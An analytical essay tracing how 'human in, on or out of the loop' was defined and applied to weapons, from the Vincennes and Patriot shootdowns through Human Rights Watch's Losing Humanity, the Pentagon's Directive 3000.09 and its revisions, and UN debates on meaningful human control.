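On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes carried Aegis, which Singer says was in Semi-Automatic that day, the mode that leaves the least to the machine. The section on the ship's combat system settings is blank in the released version of the official account, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), but the sequence of events fits Singer's description. One sailor asked for a spoken order before pressing the button that authorised firing, and the captain, Will Rogers, turned a firing key. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order. The other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, so it could not have fired until somebody released the hold.

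The airliner was on a routine flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that the air force also used. It took off 27 minutes late, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats. Investigators later compared the crew's memories with the data tapes from the ship's computers. The table gives distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What the crew did and believed | What the computers recorded |
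|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Detected an aircraft and labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" | 47 miles away, sending a civilian code |
| 06:50 | Reported a military code and called it an F-14 fighter | 34 miles, climbing through 6,160 feet, civilian code only |
| 06:51 | Told the admiral they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away | 29 miles, 7,000 feet |
| 06:52 | Rogers held his fire at 20 miles | 10,000 feet, climbing |
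| 06:53 | Heard reports that it was descending; Rogers decided to fire | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing |
| 06:54 | Fired two missiles | Missiles hit it at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

The false military code probably came from the design of the equipment used to question aircraft transponders, the devices that send identifying codes. An operator chose where to direct the questioning by marking a patch of sky on his console, but the mark did not follow the aircraft. The operator on the Vincennes left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship, so the equipment kept questioning whatever was at the airport. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, and that day's atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship. The operator announced an F-14, and somebody typed "F-14" next to the track on one of the large screens.

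A petty officer also called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the console in front of him would have shown it climbing. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously bends new data to fit what he already expects. The investigators also considered a mix-up, in which he read out the falling distance and others heard it as altitude. Another sailor clearly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

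Singer argues that the hard data showed an airliner but the crew trusted the computer, and that none of the 18 sailors and officers on the command team would challenge it. The official evidence contradicts most of this. The tapes show that the computer had the right altitude and the right code, and the investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on it alone. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand. The military was investigating itself, and the tapes could not show what Rogers had on his own display. But the tapes are much better evidence than the crew's memories, which conflicted with the tapes and, in places, with each other. If the crew had a bias, it was towards colleagues' reports. Singer may still be partly right about how the bias worked, since a guess that somebody has typed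 onto a large screen looks just like something the computer has worked out.

Rogers had more time than any operator in the invented example, but he could not use much of it. He made his decision about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the threat. General George Crist, the regional commander, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. For the rest of the time, Rogers was mostly watching the boats. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment onto the control room floor. The large screens he relied on could not show altitude in real time.

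Crist also noted that Rogers practised "command by negation", a naval custom in which subordinates go ahead unless the commander objects. The custom puts the commander on the loop for his subordinates' decisions. It works when subordinates are reliable, and it made Rogers depend even more on the officer beside him, who handled the air threat. That officer could have seen the true altitude by glancing at his console. He later said he had no reason to doubt the men reporting the altitude.

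A second human was also in the loop. The crew of the Vincennes asked Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded American forces in the Gulf from another ship, to approve the attack. He agreed on condition that they warn the aircraft first, but he had no live data link and could not check what they told him. The crew sent warnings on the emergency frequencies, which the pilot probably wasn't listening to during a busy climb. The captain of the Sides, a frigate 18 miles away that was not in a gunfight, judged that the same aircraft was no threat, and some of his crew thought it was a pilgrim flight. His decision was much easier, however, because the airliner was not heading for his ship.

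The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about which mistake mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report was decisive, since Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft coming straight at him even without it. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe himself had at first told the public, wrongly, that the aircraft was diving and was outside its air corridor.

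The investigators recommended no punishment. Crist wanted to send the air warfare officer a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew it on Crowe's advice. The Pentagon promised better displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe insisted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". Time summed up the outcome in its headline, *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, and the habit of blaming operators has since become a subject in its own right.

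### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three men in them. Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same weeks. Friendly aircraft were therefore two of eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. This rate led the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre to request a separate study of human performance.

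The Tornado was returning to base in Kuwait. A British military inquiry found that Patriot's computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the aircraft had not answered the coded signal. The battery did not yet have its full communications equipment, so its crew could not easily compare their picture with anyone else's. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. Singer writes of only a few seconds and of machine judgment trumping human decisions. A minute is much longer, but the crew had little information to judge by except an icon and a missing reply.

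The F/A-18 case is harder to fit to any label. According to Paul Scharre's later book *Army of None*, the crew had left Patriot in automatic mode but, after the first accident, kept the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. The computer then reported an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently to prepare for an attack, and the system fired by itself. Standby had nominally put a human back in the loop, because no missile could launch without a human action, but the officer who gave the order did not know it would make the system fire.

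The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in early 2005. It called the system a substantial success (Defense Science Board, 2005) but, according to SpaceNews, concluded that Patriot had had too much autonomy, that troops should have played a larger part in choosing targets, and that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft had worked badly. Patriot's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, in which an automatic response makes sense. In Iraq there were few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights, so a rule that was nearly always right about fast incoming objects could be badly wrong about most of the objects in the sky. The board said the identification failures were "not exactly a surprise" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*) and was puzzled that nobody had fixed them.

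The Army had also trained its Patriot crews mainly to counter ballistic missiles. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that officers had concentrated on these missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills for keeping track of aircraft "have atrophied". This is an example of Bainbridge's irony of automation, in which operators lose the skills they need when they have to take over from an automated system.

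John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for decades, revisited the accidents in CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) and argued that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. This complicates the three labels, because the same mode could leave a well-trained crew on the loop and a badly trained one out of it. If he is right, one remedy is to spend much more time training crews to doubt the system, without changing its modes or controls.

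In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations researchers Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air defence systems from many countries and several shootdowns of civilian and friendly aircraft, including those of 1988 and 2003. They found that automation had left operators with a role that was both minimal and impossibly complex. Operators do very little until something goes wrong, and then have to judge within moments whether to trust a system whose workings they can't see. The accidents are a biased sample, since a crew that correctly overrides its system seldom makes the news. Their description still fits the Patriot crews well, but it fits the crew of the Vincennes less well because they had too much to do.

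### Drones and the move "on" the loop

Drone crews had plenty of time to decide, while air defence crews had less and less. A Predator or Reaper could circle over one place for hours while a crew, often on another continent, watched its video. A person decided whether to fire, so drones had a human in the loop in every published sense of the term. Most of the work was surveillance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009) reports that two F-16s needed six minutes to bomb Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, after Predators had spent 6,000 hours finding him. By Singer's count, the US military had a handful of drones when it went into Iraq and more than 5,300 by January 2009. In 2009 the Air Force expected to train more drone pilots than fighter and bomber pilots.

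Singer's *Wired for War*, published that January, was about how the human role would change as such machines multiplied. In his shorter essay, he noted that officials kept saying humans would always stay in the loop, but he thought humans had been leaving it for decades. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War already calculated when a B-17 should drop its bombs. A navigator who flew in a B-52 over Iraq in 1991 wrote that the computer had opened the bomb doors and released the weapons.

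Singer expected the rest of the change to come through a series of reasonable exceptions. Drones save staff only if one person can supervise several of them, but operators who control two drones instead of one perform about 50 per cent worse on average, so the drones need to do more for themselves. An enemy can jam the radio link, so a drone needs a plan for acting without it. A sniper may escape while a distant operator decides whether to shoot back, so a robot that can already point a laser at him might as well be allowed to shoot. Singer thought that once the machines had a good record, commanders would trust them with the next exception.

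The last step of this slippery slope argument is its weakest, because commanders can lose trust in a system as well as gain it. After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board wanted to give the crews more to do, a move back toward human control. Singer's argument about money and staff was stronger, because the Air Force soon gave those reasons itself.

In May 2009 the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* set out how the service expected drones to develop until its centenary. In a section called "Path to Autonomy", the planners predicted that by 2047 technology would shorten Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to "micro or nano-seconds". The four steps would become more like two, "perceive and act". Later writers repeatedly quoted the plan's prediction that "Increasingly humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on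 the loop'", which meant monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The planners also expected artificial intelligence to let machines make combat decisions within legal and policy limits, not necessarily with any human input.

The planners said political and military leaders would first have to settle whether machines should make lethal decisions at all, in what circumstances, and who would be responsible for mistakes. Commanders would set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of one, much as they already set rules of engagement for their troops. People would keep the ability to override the system or change its level of autonomy "instantaneously". The more modest near-term plan was for one pilot to handle several aircraft on routine journeys, with a man in the loop, which might cut the crews needed for those journeys by up to 40 per cent.

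The override is hard to reconcile with the speeds in the same section. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something simple, so a drone that completed its cycle in one microsecond could go through 250,000 cycles before the person's hand moved. Unlike the operator of the invented gun in the countdown position, the supervisor could not veto a particular decision. She could only change the rules for later decisions or call the aircraft off. That may be valuable when a drone has a long flight before it attacks, because she can stop it hours ahead, but it is very little use once the shooting starts. The planners used "on the loop" for both situations without distinguishing between them.

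It is unclear who first wrote "on the loop" in this sense. The Air Force put both phrases in quotation marks and then explained the second, which suggests that only some of its readers knew the term. *Path to Autonomy*, posted in August 2009 on the robot ethics blog *Moral Machines*, remarked that the shift from "man in the loop" to "man on the loop" seemed only to reinforce the shrinking of the human role. Sheridan and Verplank had already described the arrangement in 1978, and Phalanx crews had worked under it since the early 1980s.

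In February 2014 the Air Force replaced the plan with *RPA Vector*. Its section on autonomy does not use "on the loop" but describes people "overseeing" autonomous systems and working in teams with them. The planners wrote that autonomy changes how humans do their tasks without replacing them. In the near term, one crew could control several aircraft only if there were "no lethal effects". But the planners still thought the technology could one day let drones select and attack targets independently, once the Air Force and the Pentagon had dealt with the legal, moral and ethical questions. The change was mostly one of wording, and Human Rights Watch had already quoted the older wording in 2012 as evidence of where the military was heading.

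## 2012 and 2013: Losing Humanity and the Pentagon directive

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that quoted the Air Force. The two organisations wanted a treaty to ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, before anyone built one. Some experts expected such weapons within 20 to 30 years. On 21 November the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first public policy of any country on these weapons. *Losing Humanity* sorted weapons by whether a human was in, on or out of the loop, but the directive did not use the word "loop".

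### The three definitions

Human Rights Watch wrote that people "often" divide robotic weapons into three categories according to how far humans are involved:

| Category | Definition in *Losing Humanity* |
|---|---|
| In the loop | "Robots that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command" |
| On the loop | Robots able to "select targets and deliver force under the oversight of a human operator", provided that this person "can override the robots' actions" |
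| Out of the loop | Robots "capable of selecting targets and delivering force without any human input or interaction" |

The first definition could describe a robot that needs a command before it picks a target, or one that picks a target by itself and needs a command only to shoot. Sharkey's scale separates these arrangements, but here both count as in the loop. The third definition is probably stricter than it needs to be. Taken literally, "any human input" would exclude every weapon, because a soldier has to launch or switch on all of them.

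The meaning of "loop" also changes within the report. One of its examples is the X-47B, a US Navy prototype that took off, flew a programmed mission and came back in response to an operator's mouse clicks. Human Rights Watch described the human as on the loop, but the aircraft was unarmed, so that loop concerned flying and not the use of weapons.

### What Human Rights Watch drew on

Human Rights Watch cited no source for the three-way division. Its notes mostly support the claim that humans were being removed from the loop. Besides the Air Force's plan, it quoted a Pentagon roadmap for unmanned systems that envisaged "gradually reducing the degree of human control", and a 2011 roadmap for ground robots that set "supervised autonomy" as the current goal and "full autonomy" as the ultimate one. A 2004 Navy document described underwater vehicles that could find and destroy an enemy by themselves,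 but called the idea futuristic.

The same militaries were also promising to keep humans in charge. The Pentagon said that people would control decisions to use lethal force "for the foreseeable future", and the British Ministry of Defence wrote in 2011 that it "currently" did not intend to build weapons that operate without human intervention. An Israeli commander told a reporter that his army would have to keep a man in the loop for its new border guns "at least in the initial phases". Human Rights Watch welcomed the assurances but pointed out that each left room for a change of policy. That is a fair reading, but the wording is weak evidence that the militaries planned such a change. A roadmap shows what some planners hope to buy, and the Air Force dropped its own "on the loop" sentence within five years.

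Human Rights Watch relied on a small group of writers for its concepts. It took its definition of autonomy from Armin Krishnan's book *Killer Robots* (2009), its account of the C-RAM operator's half-second veto from Singer, and its definition of automation bias from the philosopher Peter Asaro. It took the distinction between automatic and autonomous machines from Sharkey, whom its researchers also interviewed by telephone that September.

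### When "on the loop" counts as fully autonomous

Human Rights Watch proposed to ban "fully autonomous weapons", a term that covers both out-of-the-loop weapons and on-the-loop weapons with so little human supervision that they are effectively out of the loop. Its examples include C-RAM, which gives the operator about half a second to intervene. The operator of Mantis, a German base-defense system, "only has to monitor" guns that can fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target, and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator could stop them. In an American test in August 2012, one person commanded a swarm of small aircraft with a laptop and a military radio. Many experts doubted that anyone could effectively oversee dozens or hundreds of such aircraft, so a swarm could be an out-of-the-loop weapon in practice.

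The rule would also prevent manufacturers from evading the proposed treaty ban by adding a screen and a stop button that nobody had time to press.

A note to this passage cites Major Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer whose warning is valuable to Human Rights Watch because he supported what he called lethal autonomous robots. Thurnher wanted them to have some kind of human override, but wrote that the oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement". However, an operator who approves engagements is in the loop. If a rubber stamp provides no supervision, an in-the-loop weapon can also be fully autonomous in practice, but Human Rights Watch applied the test only to weapons with a human on the loop.

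*Losing Humanity* also gave no threshold for when a supervised weapon becomes effectively out of the loop. The operator of the hypothetical ship's gun has 22 seconds to stop a slow missile and 2 seconds to stop a fast one. Human Rights Watch would presumably call the second case effectively out of the loop, but a treaty would need to specify where between 2 and 22 seconds the change happens, or at least who decides.

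*Losing Humanity* classed weapons with very limited human supervision as fully autonomous, but it made an exception for Phalanx and similar defences, which have about the most limited supervision of any weapons in service. Human Rights Watch treated them as automatic, following Sharkey, who reserved "autonomous" for machines that operate in open and unstructured surroundings. It saw them as a step towards autonomy and had concerns about them, but its proposed ban would not cover them. Under this approach, the amount of supervision does not matter if the weapon is simple enough. The exception has a reasonable motive, since these guns are mostly stationary and fire at incoming munitions, but it depends on the machine and its surroundings, which the three loop terms do not describe.

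### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. It cannot have been a reply to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, published two days earlier, because no department drafts and clears such a document that quickly. A working group led by Paul Scharre had written it, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The Pentagon released it quietly while news of *Losing Humanity* was still spreading, as Gubrud (2012) noted that week in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

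| Category | Definition | Permitted without special approval |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by a human operator" | Lethal or non-lethal force |
| Human-supervised autonomous weapon system | Selects and engages targets by itself, but lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur" | Defending crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not selecting humans as targets |
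| Autonomous weapon system | "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" | Non-lethal measures against equipment, such as some electronic jamming |

The directive's human-supervised category is a subset of its autonomous one, so although its three categories look like the loop categories, they do not match them. Its main distinction is between weapons whose targets a person has selected and weapons that select their own. A weapon in the second group that a person can stop is classed as human-supervised, but it is still autonomous. In the loop vocabulary, "on" sits between "in" and "out", which makes it easy to think of as a compromise.

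Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve any use outside the last column, once before formal development and again before troops receive the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive these requirements, except the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

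For every weapon the directive covers, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require judgment at any particular moment, so a commander might exercise it by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on. This flexibility lets the standard apply to both a rifle-sized drone and a cruiser, but it also makes the standard hard to violate. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* asked whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet it, and the directive does not settle the question.

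Other clauses of the directive address the four questions more directly than the loop terms do. On timing, a weapon must complete its engagement within the period its commander intended, or else break off or ask for more human input. On information, the controls must be understandable to trained operators and show them the system's status. Operators of human-supervised weapons must be able to stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must act with care and within the law of war, but the directive does not settle how to divide blame among them.

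Readers immediately disagreed about what the policy meant. Gubrud wrote that at first glance it looked like "a stony rejection" of the proposed ban, with a presumption that the United States would go ahead. Human Rights Watch called it in effect a moratorium with waivers, since the Pentagon could not use lethal autonomous weapons unless senior officials made an exception. Both were describing the same approval rule, but with different expectations of how often officials would say yes. Human Rights Watch also wrote that the directive set a basic requirement for a human to be "in the loop" for lethal decisions, an error that officials would later make as well. Under the directive, a ship's defences may destroy an attacking aircraft, including its pilot, without anyone commanding the shot.

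### Five weapons under both vocabularies

The table below applies the published definitions to five weapons. Three of them are not American, so the right-hand column gives the category the Pentagon's definitions would suggest, not a binding ruling.

| Weapon | What the human does | Loop term | Directive's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator drone | Selects the target and fires | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
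| Phalanx, automatic mode | Can hold fire | On the loop, perhaps effectively out | Human-supervised autonomous |
| Iron Dome | Commands each launch, almost immediately | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun, as tested in 2010 | Commands the gun to fire | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| SGR-A1, reported automatic mode | May or may not be able to stop it | On or out of the loop | Autonomous |
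| Harpy | Launches it towards an area | Out of the loop | Autonomous, though arguable until 2023 |

The Predator is easy to classify, and Human Rights Watch itself used armed drones to match "in the loop" to "semi-autonomous". But the Predator carried the Hellfire, a missile that follows a laser spot the crew holds on the target. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by laser, so it covers the drone but arguably not its missile. The directive also requires that a semi-autonomous drone that loses radio contact not choose new targets for itself, a rule the loop term lacks.

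The Pentagon and Human Rights Watch classify Phalanx differently. Under the Pentagon's definition, Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, so the American navy has had autonomous weapons since 1980. Human Rights Watch considers Phalanx automatic, so it could write in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist". Each claim is correct under its own definition. The Pentagon applies the word "autonomous" more broadly because it considers only who selects the target, whereas Human Rights Watch also considers how predictable the weapon's surroundings are.

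Iron Dome, which Israel uses against rockets and artillery shells from up to 70 kilometres away, shows how easily approval and veto are confused. According to *Losing Humanity*, the computer recommends a response within a split second and the operator must immediately decide whether to give the command to fire. The operator is therefore in the loop, because firing requires their approval. Yet in its later review, Human Rights Watch listed Iron Dome with Phalanx and C-RAM as comparable to the Pentagon's human-supervised weapons, whose operators have a veto. *Losing Humanity* describes the human's part in such defences as "accepting or overriding the computer's plan of action", which covers both arrangements.

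The directive would put Iron Dome in the semi-autonomous category because its 2012 glossary defines target selection as the determination that a target "is to be engaged". The computer may find the rocket, track it and recommend the shot, but the operator selects the target by approving the shot. The category is the same whether the operator has one second or an hour to do so.

The SGR-A1, which *Losing Humanity* calls the SGR-1, is a stationary robot that South Korea installed along the Demilitarized Zone for testing in 2010. Its heat and motion sensors could detect people two miles away by day and one mile at night. It then alerted a command centre, where soldiers could talk to the person through the robot and decide whether to use its machine gun or grenade launcher. Reports at the time said it could not fire without a human command. But the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had reported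 in 2007 that the robot had an automatic mode "in which it can make the decision". According to Sharkey, the South Korean government made similar statements, then changed its position and took them off its websites.

Nobody outside the programme could therefore tell which row of the table was true. The loop terms do not help, because they describe how soldiers are using a weapon, not what it could do after somebody turns a switch. The Pentagon's 2012 definitions have a similar weakness, because they depend on what a weapon "is intended" to engage. If an American sentry gun did have such a mode, using it against people would fall outside the exemption for supervised defences, so it would need senior approval.

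The Harpy is the hardest to classify. This Israeli weapon, something between a drone and a cruise missile, flies to an area, searches for radar signals from enemy air defences, and dives onto the source with an explosive warhead. A person decides to launch it and where to send it, but no one chooses which radar it hits. On Human Rights Watch's definitions that should be out of the loop, and Scharre and Horowitz later classed it that way. But Human Rights Watch listed the Harpy among the precursors and concluded that humans "still retain control over the decisions to use lethal force" in all of them. It may have been counting the launch as the decision, though that reasoning would keep almost any weapon in the loop. Sharkey objects to the later choice of target, because the Harpy cannot tell an air defence radar from one that an enemy has put on a school.

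The Pentagon's 2012 wording left the same loophole. It let a semi-autonomous weapon engage a "specific target group" that an operator had selected, but did not define how specific the group had to be. Someone could have argued that "the enemy radars in this valley" was a group. The wording did cause confusion. Human Rights Watch, for example, paraphrased the category as covering "types of targets". The 2023 text closed the loophole by defining the term as a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla, and adding that a general class or type of target does not count. Under that definition the Harpy is an autonomous weapon.

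### Objections from engineers and lawyers

The Defense Science Board had rejected this kind of classification before either document appeared. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, published in July 2012, the Board advised the Pentagon to abandon "levels of autonomy", the family of scales that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. It thought the levels focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected that a level suggests a machine has one fixed degree of independence for a whole mission, when the division of work can change between phases and looks different to a pilot and to a commander. The Board wanted designers to specify which decisions and responsibilities go to the human and which to the computer, for each phase and each rank. It held that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, because humans supervise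 all of them to some degree.

The objection applies to most of the weapons in the table. The SGR-A1 changes category with its mode, and the Harpy is under close human control until launch and under none afterward. But the Board was advising designers, who need to know in detail how a system divides its work. An official deciding whether a weapon needs three senior signatures needs a yes or a no, which a chart of functions by phase does not provide. The Pentagon's directive kept a few broad categories for this purpose instead of using a scale.

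Marra and McNeil, who approached the subject from law, thought commentators were arguing about whether humans would leave the loop without settling what independence from humans meant. They proposed replacing that single question with three attributes: a weapon's need for an operator, its adaptability and its freedom to change the plan. These attributes distinguish Phalanx and the Harpy from the weapons that people fear. Both go long stretches without an operator, but neither copes well with surprises or can do much except look for the kind of object it was built to hit. A future drone that needed little supervision, adapted well and could change its plan would be very different from a Harpy, though both would be out of the loop. The attributes describe weapons better than the loop terms do, but they have no cut-off points, which makes them a worse basis for a rule.

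The most direct answer to Human Rights Watch came from Thurnher, the officer in its footnote, and Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College. They disputed its argument that machines could not follow two rules of the law of war. The first requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians. The second, proportionality, forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch argued that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy requires understanding intentions, and that proportionality is a subjective judgment. It had considered the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposed "ethical governor", software that would first check an attack against a list of yes-or-no prohibitions and then use an algorithm to weigh likely civilian damage against military value. Arkin said it was too early to know whether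 this would work.

In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher replied that Human Rights Watch had confused two legal questions. The first is whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, because it cannot be aimed at a military target in any circumstances or because it causes unnecessary suffering. The second is whether a particular use of a lawful weapon is unlawful. Using a machine that cannot recognise civilians would be unlawful in a city. But that inability does not make the weapon itself unlawful, because it could be used where there are no civilians, such as against tanks in an empty desert or warships far from shipping lanes.

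On proportionality, Schmitt and Thurnher replied that armed forces already estimate civilian harm with a standard procedure that a computer could carry out. They doubted that machines would soon be able to judge military advantage, but argued that people could set a cautious limit on acceptable harm before the mission and program the machine to stay within it. They concluded that a ban was premature and might deprive armies of weapons that would kill fewer civilians than existing ones.

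Schmitt and Thurnher have the stronger argument on existing law. Human Rights Watch needed to show that no lawful use was possible, and the desert case is hard to answer. Schmitt and Thurnher's answer on proportionality is weaker. A limit that a commander sets in advance reflects the target's value at that time, and the enemy may have surrendered or the front may have moved before the machine reaches the target. The main disagreement is over how old a human judgment can be and still count as a judgment about *this* attack, and neither vocabulary records how old the judgment is. Human Rights Watch could also lose the legal point and still argue for a ban, since governments can ban a weapon that current law allows. Its claims about what computers could never do have become less convincing. Its objection that a machine feels no compassion does not depend on how capable the machine is, and its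 argument about who would answer for a wrongful killing became a separate debate.

### The 2023 revision and the one ordered in 2026

The 2012 directive would lapse after ten years unless it was renewed within five. An amendment of May 2017, included in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), left the judgment standard in place. A full rewrite took effect on 25 January 2023. It lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, by Breaking Defense's count, and added a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits.

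The most visible change in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) was that "human operator" became "operator" and "human-supervised" became "operator-supervised". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) noted the missing word but found that the policy had not radically changed. The deletion probably matters little by itself, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person and the standard still refers to "human judgment".

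Other edits have more practical effect. In 2012, supervised weapons could defend crewed bases and vehicles without senior review. They can now also defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and the weapon no longer has to be at the base it protects. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is stricter. It covers only weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously, so a sentry gun like the SGR-A1 would not qualify if it had the reported switch. An engagement must stay within an intended area as well as an intended time. Displays should make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. The Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" in 2003 lacked that information.

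Two changes have received less attention than they deserve. The urgent-need waiver no longer excludes the legal review, although the department's separate rules on the law of war still apply. The definition of target selection also changed, from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged to its "identification" for engagement. Iron Dome's operator selects the target by approving it under the older wording, but the computer could be said to select it under the newer one. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they still let semi-autonomous weapons identify *potential* targets for an operator to choose from, but "determination" was clearer.

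The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records that the department acquired a secondary name, the Department of War, in 2025. The directive did not change that year. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January 2026 memo on military AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The word "apparently" matters because the directive itself remained in force, and later proposals to revise it were based on that assumption.

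On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the order as a sweeping revision of the previous administration's limits on military AI. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the secretary that he worried a fast rewrite could cut testing short or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have made a new version public by the start of December, so the January 2023 text is still the one to cite.

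The proposals for the next version differ over what needs changing. CSIS wants the definition of a weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, which the current text leaves out if it is not itself a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions, and still pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous and "on the loop" with operator-supervised weapons. In July, a Senate panel approved rules that would spell out the judgment standard. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists requirements for human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe return to manual control, adequate data for the people in control, and records of how the system selected its targets, but no minimum time in which to use any of these.

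## 2013 to 2026: the United Nations talks

Human Rights Watch warned in 2012 that some weapons with a person on the loop might effectively operate without human control. Campaigners soon raised the same doubt about weapons with a person in the loop. By the time diplomats took up the subject in Geneva, they were arguing less about whether a human was in, on or out of the loop than about the quality of human involvement.

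The philosopher Peter Asaro, whose account of automation bias Human Rights Watch had used, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the law of war and human rights law both presuppose a person who weighs each killing, so nobody may give a machine the authority to initiate one. He thought that having a person nominally in control was not enough. The person deciding must have suitable training, enough information about the target and enough time to deliberate, and must be answerable for the decision. A diagram of a weapon's controls cannot show whether these conditions are met.

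Article 36 is a small British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons. In 2013 it called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and the phrase caught on. British ministers had promised that their weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 wanted to know what that promise ruled out. Its best-known example is a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. She is in the loop under the usual definitions because nothing fires without her, but a simple relay could replace her.

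Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the ethicist Heather Roff later set out what the phrase requires in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the aim of the attack, how the weapon works and where it will be used. A person should be able to act in time, and someone should be accountable for the result. The worker at the nitroglycerin factory would not have the information this requires.

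Roff and Moyes set no minimum time or amount of information for human control, so two governments could both endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about which weapons met the standard. Article 36 treated this as an advantage because it wanted states to negotiate the details. The vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, but it also let a state object to the phrase without saying which weapons it wanted to protect.

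### Tests for a particular weapon

Noel Sharkey's scale of human control has five levels. At level 1, a person finds and considers the target. At level 2, a program lists targets and a person chooses from them. At level 3, the program suggests a single target, which a person must approve. At level 4, a person has a limited time to veto the program's choice, and at level 5 no human is involved. Sharkey's main distinction is between levels 2 and 3.

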